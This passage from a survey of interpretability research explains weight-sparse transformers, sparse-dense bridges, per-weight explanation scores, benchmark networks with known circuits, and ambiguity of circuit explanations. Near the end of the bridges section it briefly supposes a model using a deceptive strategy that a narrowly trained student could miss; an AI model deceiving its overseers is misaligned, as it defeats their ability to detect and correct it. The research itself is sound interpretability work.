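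The remaining features still have some use. For 76% of a set of common two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, while single neurons almost never were. A feature can track a real pattern in text even if the original MLP has no corresponding part.

Transcoders make activations sparse, but the connections between their features can still be dense. Some of those connections may be interference weights, side effects of superposition that contribute nothing useful to the model's behaviour. The essay *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* gives interference weights as the main reason for making the weights themselves sparse. If nearly all the weights are zero, few of these useless connections can remain.

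### Training with one weight in a thousand

Gao and colleagues first trained weight-sparse transformers from scratch on Python code, without imitating any other network. After every training step, they keep the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Here is an invented matrix with four weights, two of which may be nonzero:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
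| Before the step | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| After the optimiser's update | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| After keeping the largest two | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The optimiser still calculates updates for weights that are zero, so a zero weight can become nonzero and replace one that was in use. The set of connections can therefore change during training, whereas ordinary pruning chooses which connections to keep after training.

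At the start of training, every weight may be nonzero. Over the first half of training, the fraction that may be nonzero falls steadily to its target, about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues found that this gradual reduction helped considerably. They also tried penalising the expected number of nonzero weights with random gates, like those used to train masks, but this gave slightly worse predictions at every level of sparsity.

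The biases and word embeddings are sparse too. A separate dense table adjusts the prediction using only the latest token, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow one another. The activations are also mildly sparse, with about one in four nonzero at each point where a layer reads or writes.

A neuron with few connections can't easily read a concept that is spread over hundreds of residual stream channels, so training tends to put each concept in a few places. At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser worsens predictions but shrinks the circuits. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves predictions and also shrinks the circuits, since there are more possible connections where those weights can go.

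To compare sparse and dense models, Gao and colleagues trained masks for 20 simple coding tasks, using the node-pruning method described earlier. The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted the training text equally well.

However, the measure of size favours sparse models. Gao and colleagues count edges, which are nonzero weights between the nodes that the mask keeps. If ten neurons read from ten channels, a dense matrix has 100 edges, while a sparse one may have only a few. Some of the reduction would therefore appear even if both circuits had the same number of nodes. But the replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, usually found smaller circuits in sparse models even when size was measured in nodes, so counting edges does not explain the whole difference.

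Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Current chips process scattered nonzero weights inefficiently, and many neurons stop being active during training. Gao and colleagues don't expect the method ever to produce a frontier model. According to a summary of their work, the main goal is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

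Weight-sparse models become harder to interpret beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a problem that Barez and colleagues still list as unsolved. Other researchers have used the training method with less sparsity. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses models with about 416 million parameters that predict steps in mathematical proofs, with up to 90% of the weights set to zero. The sparsest models trained by Gao and colleagues keep only one weight in a thousand.

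### How a sparse network closes a quotation mark

In one of the sparse models, the circuit for closing a Python string with the matching quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow completely.

The model has separate tokens for an opening bracket with a double quotation mark and an opening bracket with a single one. In the first MLP, one neuron responds positively to both tokens, so it detects quotations. A second neuron is positive for the double mark and negative for the single one, so its sign shows the type of quotation mark.

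A later attention head then carries the type to the end of the string. The head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value, the information it moves. The query is a positive constant, so the last token attends most to whichever token has the largest key. Suppose the query is 1 and the text so far is `print("hello`:

| Token | Key (detector) | Value (type) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
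| `print` | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| `("` | 4 | 1 | 0.96 |
| `hello` | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

The head's output is 0.96 × 1 = 0.96, which raises the score for a double quotation mark. If the string had opened with a single quotation mark, the value would be −1 and the output −0.96, which would raise the score for a single quotation mark.

Some evidence for this account comes from outside the pruned circuit. When Gao and colleagues fixed the query at a constant throughout the training text, the full model's loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero, so a constant preserves about 82% of what the query contributes. Even on ordinary code, the channel that carries the quote type at the end of the circuit is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere.

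The quotation circuit is a favourable example, because it is one of three that Gao and colleagues chose to interpret by hand for their apparent simplicity. Each took about a day. The quotation circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. The main channels of a second circuit, which counts brackets, have 283 such connections, and Gao and colleagues think that circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

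### What single weights do

A circuit explains what some weights do on one task, but the same weights may do other things on other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short description can cover a weight's role across all the kinds of text the model was trained on.

They set one MLP weight to zero and record where the model's predictions change most. A language model reads those passages and writes up to 100 short Python functions, each of which tries to identify the tokens where the weight matters. The researchers score each function by restoring the weight in only some places:

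recovery = share of the damage undone by restoring the weight where the function applies

inverse = share of the damage undone by restoring it everywhere else

score = the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only on tokens where the function applies reduces the damage to 0.0001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it on all other tokens instead reduces the damage only to 0.0008, the inverse is 0.2. The score is then 0.8, above the 0.75 that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim require. They also reject any function that applies to more than half of tokens, since restoring a weight almost everywhere would undo the damage without explaining anything.

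They tested the sparse model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed:

| Model | Same text used to write the function | One new sample of text | Reliably across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
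| Replication, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Replication, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The workshop version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives higher figures of 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which match the results for one new sample. Many weights have such small effects that a function can pass on one sample by luck, and the stricter test removes most of these cases. In Pythia, less than half of the variation in scores between weights persisted across samples, compared with 85% to 90% in the sparse models. The later version's abstract gives a third range for sparse models, 12% to 31%, which matches none of the columns.

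The replication's two models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training data. About 10% of the sparse model's nonzero weights passed the strict test, compared with 1.5% of the dense model's. Pass rates changed by up to 30 percentage points when a different language model wrote the functions, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also claim that the great majority of parameters in sparse models have explanations, but they count the zeros as explained. Among the weights that do something, 85% to 90% failed the strict test. Some of these may have a clear role that a short function about nearby tokens can't express. One weight in the quotation circuit makes a closing mark less likely while a string is still open. The best function that looked only at the current token scored −0.98, while one that could look back up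 to eight tokens scored 0.83.

A good score shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. This can still be more informative than labelling a whole neuron. For example, one neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues responds to numbers in general, but separate input weights matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers.

### An attack that also works on dense models

These results describe sparse models, so applying them to dense models requires evidence that the two kinds work alike. Gao and colleagues offer some from the bracket-counting circuit, which determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two.

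In this circuit, a channel marks every opening bracket, and an attention head averages that channel over all the tokens so far. A second head compares the average with a threshold to decide whether the list is nested. Suppose the threshold is 0.15:

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket, correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets, correct |
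| Flat list after a comment with an extra bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets, wrong |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One bracket, wrong |

The last two rows list ways to fool a model that averages when it should count. Gao and colleagues tried both on the full sparse model, and both worked. They then found that long nested lists also fooled dense models of similar ability.

This is impressive evidence for the sparse circuit, because the circuit predicted a failure that nobody had trained the mask to reproduce. It is weaker evidence about the dense models. As Gao and colleagues say, the dense models' failure shows that the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse training, but a dense model could fail on long lists for a different reason than the sparse model does. It might lose track of distant brackets, or its training data might have included few long nested lists. Gao and colleagues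 report the transfer only for long lists, not for the comment with an extra bracket.

Combining the two attacks could distinguish between these explanations. If a dense model averages, adding unmatched opening brackets to a comment before a long nested list should raise the average and restore the correct answer. If the model has lost track of the list, the extra brackets should help less reliably.

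Gao and colleagues also compared the loss on individual tokens. Sparse and dense models have high loss on largely the same tokens, and their losses correlate about as strongly as those of dense models trained from different random seeds. That makes a shared mechanism more plausible, but models trained on the same text could have high loss on the same tokens even if they compute their predictions in different ways.

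### Building bridges to an existing network

Comparing separately trained models can reveal only general similarities. To study one particular dense network, Gao and colleagues keep it fixed and train a weight-sparse student together with bridges between the two. The bridge before each attention layer and each MLP has an encoder that turns the dense network's activations into the student's and a decoder that does the reverse. Both are linear, except that the encoder keeps only its largest outputs and sets the rest to zero.

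If dᵢ and sᵢ are the dense and sparse activations at point i, and fᵢ and gᵢ are the encoder and decoder there, part of the loss is:

matching loss = sum over points i of [error(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + error(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)]

The error is the squared difference, adjusted for the size of the activations. Even a small error can harm the predictions if it falls in a direction that later layers depend on. Training therefore also includes mixed forward passes, which begin in one network and finish in the other. In one kind, the dense network processes the text up to some point, the encoder translates its activations, and the student finishes the pass. The other kind runs in the opposite order. For both kinds, training penalises the KL divergence between the final predictions and those of the dense network alone. The student also learns to predict the training text as usual.

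A model with four layers has eight attention and MLP blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose the dense or sparse version of each block. Only 14 of these switch between the dense and sparse networks exactly once. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on every combination, but they approximate this with only the single-switch passes.

A bridged student has to produce activations that match the dense network's at every depth. This is a much stricter requirement than ordinary distillation, which compares only the final outputs. It also makes it harder for the student to skip intermediate steps, as the replacements described in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* do. Within a single block, the student can still compute the right result in a different way from the dense network, as MoEBERT's students can.

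### Steering the dense network through its student

Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one channel in a student and translating that change into the dense network. They compare the channel's activation on the actual prompt with its activation on an alternative prompt, then calculate:

change in dense activations = strength × (alternative activation − actual activation) × direction

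The direction comes from the decoder and describes how this channel appears in the dense network. The strength ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full difference). If the channel is 2 for a double quotation mark and −2 for a single one, the difference from double to single is −4, so a strength of ½ changes the dense activations by ½ × (−4) = −2 times the direction.

The first experiment used a four-layer dense model and a four-layer student whose quotation circuit resembled the one described above. Gao and colleagues chose the channel that records the type of quotation mark at the input to the last attention layer. They gave the dense model a double-quoted string and moved the channel towards its value for a single-quoted string. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

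The second experiment used another student of the same dense model. In Python, `while True` is followed by a colon and `return True` by a new line. One channel at the input to the student's last MLP is strongly negative on lines that begin with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. Gao and colleagues gave the dense model code ending in `return True` and moved the channel towards its value for `while True`. This made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the first experiment. They describe the result as consistent with partly editing the dense model's representation of the line.

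Both results show that a direction chosen in the student corresponds to one that affects the dense model's behaviour, but not that the two networks' circuits match. The decoder learns to reconstruct dense activations from sparse ones, so if both networks encode the type of quotation mark at the same depth, it will learn to map one encoding to the other, even if the networks compute the type in completely different ways. Each change also comes just before the last layer of its kind, so it tests little of the earlier computation.

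It is also unclear how much the sparse student contributed. One could find a similar direction without it by subtracting the dense model's average activation over many single-quoted strings from its average over many double-quoted ones. If steering along that direction worked equally well, training the student would have used more compute than necessary.

Testing a whole circuit would mean checking its intermediate steps in the dense model. For the quotation circuit, one could translate the detector as well as the type, then weaken only the detector. If the dense model uses the same method, its last token should attend less to the opening mark, even though the type recorded there hasn't changed. One could also find an unexpected weakness in a bridged student, as with the long lists, and check whether its own dense model has it but other dense models of similar ability do not.

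Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they don't report how often a student's predictions agree with the dense model's. This is an important gap because ordinary students often fail to match their teachers' predictions. There seems to be little published follow-up on bridges. The replication's code can train them, but its write-up includes no results for them.

To use less compute on frontier models, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged student only on a narrow but important kind of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. Such a student could miss a deceptive strategy that the original model uses only in situations absent from the student's training data.

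## Testing the methods on networks whose structure is known, and on new inputs

Researchers usually don't know how a dense network works, so they can't check a converted version against a known answer. They can instead build a network around a known mechanism and see whether a method finds it. They can also look for rival explanations that pass the same tests, and compare the converted network with the original on unfamiliar inputs. These checks add to the controls in earlier sections, such as shuffled weights, random networks, nonsense tasks and adversarial ablation.

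### Building a network around a known circuit

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. Each step of the program occupies known parts of the network, so researchers can check whether a method finds them. But compiled networks look very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no features in superposition, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*.

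Gupta and colleagues trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits. They took 85 of the circuits from compiled programs, and the last is a simplified circuit for identifying the indirect object of a sentence. The training uses interchange interventions, another name for resampling ablation, and adjusts the network to produce the output that the known circuit predicts after each intervention.

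The three-unit network, which outputs h1 + h2 − h3, shows why this isn't enough. Say the program has one step, computing ReLU(x), which h1 is meant to carry out. At x = 2, giving h1 its activation from x = 4 should change the output to 4. The network outputs 4 + 2 − 2 = 4, so it passes, as it would for any other pair of inputs, even though h2 and h3 also affect the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the activations of parts outside the circuit, and penalise any change in the output. The network fails this stricter test, because swapping h2 in the same way gives 2 + 4 − 2 = 4 when the output should have stayed at 2.

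Training continued until the networks passed both kinds of test on all the validation data. But setting parts outside the circuit to zero (zero ablation) still affected the output. Gupta and colleagues say the circuits may therefore not be entirely true, although many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

They used 16 of the networks to compare methods for finding circuits, scoring each method by how well it separated true connections from false ones. ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing with a mask over whole components. A randomly chosen ACDC score was higher than a randomly chosen probing score about 74% of the time. Subnetwork probing with a mask over connections came closer to ACDC, and a method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did about as well.

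This ranking may not hold for ordinary networks. Mask training depends on gradients, and the built networks had very small ones, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained them to pass every test. On GPT-2, Bhaskar and colleagues found that their masks matched the model's output much better than ACDC's circuits did. A failure caused by unusual gradients would not support Gupta and colleagues' argument that a method which fails on their simple networks won't give faithful results on the largest language models. Success on the built networks would not guarantee much either, because each one does only one task, while a language model's circuits share the same network with thousands of others.

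### A language model with known neurons

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer test network that handles ordinary language and trained it on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but for each token it keeps only the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The MLP's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known directions, one per active neuron. The network is one of 35 that they trained and released, which differ in width and in how many neurons can be active.

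To test whether the neurons are readable, a language model described each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 20 other texts would activate it. The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model that predicts text equally well, 66.7% for neurons in an equally wide dense model, and 50% for guessing. These neurons are therefore good candidates for the units a method should find.

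Although the neurons are known, Korznikov and colleagues still had to search for the circuits by ablation, and some circuits had backups. After "She brushed her hair and looked in the", setting all but three neurons to zero kept the probability of "mirror" at 96% of its original value. Removing only those three from the full model still left it at 90% of that value.

For the middle layer, Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the MLP's outputs and a transcoder to imitate the MLP. Both had 8,192 features with eight active at a time, the same as the MLP. For every real neuron, they found the learned feature whose output direction was most similar to the neuron's. The average cosine similarity was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.46 for the SAE. With 8,192 random directions in place of the learned features, it would be roughly 0.24.

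The SAE's features were therefore often far from the real neurons, although its normalised reconstruction error was only 0.038. Conditions were nearly ideal for the SAE, because every output really was a sum of a few directions from a fixed list. A sparse description can reproduce a layer's output well without using the layer's own parts. The transcoder has to learn which inputs activate each feature as well as what the feature adds to the output, which probably rules out some descriptions that fit the output but use the wrong parts.

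The transcoder also has the same form as the MLP it copies, which might explain its advantage. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by changing the number of active features and the rule for choosing them, and the transcoder did best every time. In all these tests, though, the right answer was a list of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that when transcoders are trained more than once on ordinary models, the features that recur are mostly copies of single neurons. A method that tends to copy single neurons should do well when each neuron has one role, but may do worse when a concept is spread over many neurons.

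### How compression gives neurons several roles

Korznikov and colleagues also converted in the opposite direction, training a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one with 8,192. They then measured each dense neuron's average activity when a given sparse neuron was active.

About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a typical sparse neuron. In the other direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with a dense one. The two figures fit together, since there are eight times as many sparse neurons and 20 × 8 = 160. One dense neuron combined four unrelated roles, taken from sparse neurons that deal with:

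- body parts after "own"
- verbs after "they"
- "again" or "in" after "together"
- expressions of time after "upon"

Sparse neurons that were often active together tended to share dense neurons. A dense neuron's weights also resembled a weighted average of the weights of its associated sparse neurons. The typical cosine similarity was 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

This is good evidence that compression can produce superposition in a network trained on language. Some of the measured sharing may be coincidental, because several sparse neurons are active at once and any of them could be driving the dense neuron. The study also doesn't show that ordinary dense models are compressed versions of sparse ones, because its dense network learned to copy an existing sparse one.

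The dense copy would be a harder test than the sparse original. Researchers could apply a transcoder or a parameter decomposition to the copy and check whether the method recovers the 8,192 sparse neurons. This would show whether the method can undo superposition in a case where the answer is known. Korznikov and colleagues report no such experiment.

### Whether one network has one explanation

Two conflicting explanations of a network may both pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their first example computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A".

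Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and found 85 circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 consistent labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

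Part of this ambiguity comes from the labels. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of its inputs are on. If activations above 0.5 count as "true", the neuron computes "or", but if the threshold is 1.5, it computes "and". Both labels fit, but the neuron is counting, and the search allowed only logic gates. The totals also don't show how much the circuits differ, and two of them may differ by a single connection. The perfect matches for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss.

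As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one labelled circuit.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the ambiguity, though the effect levelled off after four gates. This gives some hope that networks trained on many tasks are less ambiguous, but those networks also have many more parts. In a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the small final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that language models may behave differently, but they say anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why.

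### Stricter criteria or several valid descriptions

One response is to demand more of an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) discusses three common criteria for circuits. A circuit should reproduce the behaviour, contain nothing unnecessary, and respond like the full model when researchers remove the same parts from both. Sometimes no circuit can meet all three, but in the three-unit network h1 and h2 each do, just as each passed the tests of sufficiency and necessity.

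Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help here, because h1 and h2 are interchangeable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same point with two symmetrical pathways that can each produce the behaviour alone. It recommends a richer set of interventions, which in the three-unit network would include removing h2 and h3 separately.

The same paper also defends a more permissive response, which is that a network has no single correct explanation independent of purpose. But once researchers have fixed the questions an explanation must answer, the forms it may take and how to measure its error, there is an objective answer to which explanations do best. If several tie, researchers should report all of them. Reporting that "either h1 or h2 is enough alone" is more informative than reporting that "h1 is the circuit", and less likely to mislead.

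Some evidence from language models supports this approach. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) keeps the task fixed and varies how common the prompts' words are in the training data. Different word frequencies gave different circuits, but connections found with one set of words mostly worked with the others. In models with more than 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Different circuits therefore don't necessarily mean different mechanisms.

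Mahale (2026) reports much more serious disagreement in *Explanation Multiplicity*, a paper on whether circuits could serve as evidence under the European Union's AI Act. Mahale searched for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small using 15,840 combinations of published settings, such as the search method, the replacement activations and the measure of success. Of these, 7,561 produced a usable circuit. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections found in either circuit.

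Differences in size explain some of this, because the circuits had from 10 to 10,000 connections, and a circuit of 10 connections can overlap by at most 0.2% with one of 5,000. Mahale therefore also compared circuits of equal size, checking only whether each lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. The circuits still differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits. Agreement in the circuits' behavior, beyond what chance would produce, was only 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which counts against the idea that they all describe one mechanism.

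The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Rewording a prompt leaves the question the same, but changing the measure of success can change what counts as an answer. For example, a circuit that is sufficient for a behaviour may not be the one whose removal does the most damage. Mahale's results, which come from one model and one task, therefore reflect both real ambiguity and disagreement about what a circuit should do.

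If another explanation passes the same tests, it refutes the claim that a method has found the only mechanism. Failing to find another explanation is weaker evidence, because repeated runs of one method may share the same bias.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

A converted network can match the original on familiar data but behave differently on unfamiliar data, as some of the replication's pronoun circuits did. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested this systematically in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers to complete strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to ten deep. To choose a closing bracket, a model must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The models appeared to do this by calculating the nesting depth in the first layer and using it to direct attention in the second.

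Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. They projected its queries and keys onto a few main directions, replaced each query and key with the centre of its cluster, or gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token. They compared each simplified model with the original on bracket arrangements from the training data, on new arrangements, and on strings with deeper nesting.

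With only four of the 32 directions, the simplified model made almost the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Clustering produced a similar gap. The simplified queries and keys seemed to preserve whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but to lose some information about its exact depth. That was enough for the familiar strings, which were also much shorter, but not for harder ones.

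Giving all the attention to one token caused the opposite error. This simplified model matched the original on new arrangements, but on deeper strings it was slightly more accurate than the original, which got about 75% right. Someone who studied only the simplified model would therefore overestimate how well the original handles deep nesting. Suppose the correct bracket is round and has an attention weight of 0.4, while two square brackets have 0.3 each. The simplified model uses only the round bracket and gets the answer right, but the square brackets' combined weight of 0.6 may lead the original to the wrong answer.

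Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predict the next character of code. They trained the models on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one attention head at a time. Agreement with the original model was consistently lower on the new languages, but not on more deeply nested Java code. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the code. Reducing one head to 16 of its 64 directions lowered agreement on these words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in a new language. The head seemed to be an induction head, which copies earlier text. These comparisons included only characters that the original model predicted correctly, so they could not show cases where the simplified model did better.

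Fitting the simplifications to more varied data might shrink the gaps, but it would not help with every unfamiliar input. Some features that matter on new data may be too weak for the simplifications to preserve. The models were also small, and simplifying many heads at once could widen the gaps.

A converted network that disagrees with the original on new inputs isn't a full substitute for it. Even if the two agree on those inputs, they may not use the same mechanism, as the three-unit network showed.

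### Applying the checks to each kind of conversion

All three checks can be adapted to the five kinds of conversion, but what researchers need to compare varies:

| Conversion | Network with known structure | Rival explanations | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting parts | Compare the remaining parts with the known circuit | Train masks from different starting points | Compare outputs with the original's |
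| Grouping parts | Compare the groups with known modules | Change the random seed or the measure of similarity | Remove each group and see whether the same abilities fail |
| Rewriting the weights as a sum | Compare the components with known mechanisms | Repeat the decomposition with other seeds | Compare outputs with only the important components running |
| Training further | See whether the known circuit survives | Repeat the training and compare circuits | Compare outputs with the original's |
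| Training a student | Compare the student's features or circuits with the known ones | Train several students | Compare outputs, including after translated interventions |

Groupings and exact sums leave the network's outputs unchanged, so comparing outputs on new inputs is informative only after researchers remove or switch off some of the parts.

A network built with known structure is a useful test only if its known units suit the method. The circuits in InterpBench consist of attention heads and whole MLPs, so we can't use them to check whether a method has found the right individual weights or the right directions within a head. The toy networks used for parameter decomposition suit this better, though they are much simpler than language models.

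Networks built to have a known structure could be especially useful for studying how further training changes a network's mechanism. Draye and colleagues could not tell how much of GPT-2's original mechanism survived their sparsity training, because nobody knows that mechanism in full. They could apply the same training to an InterpBench transformer and then repeat the interchange interventions. If the transformer still gave the right answers but no longer followed its known circuit, the training would have replaced the mechanism.
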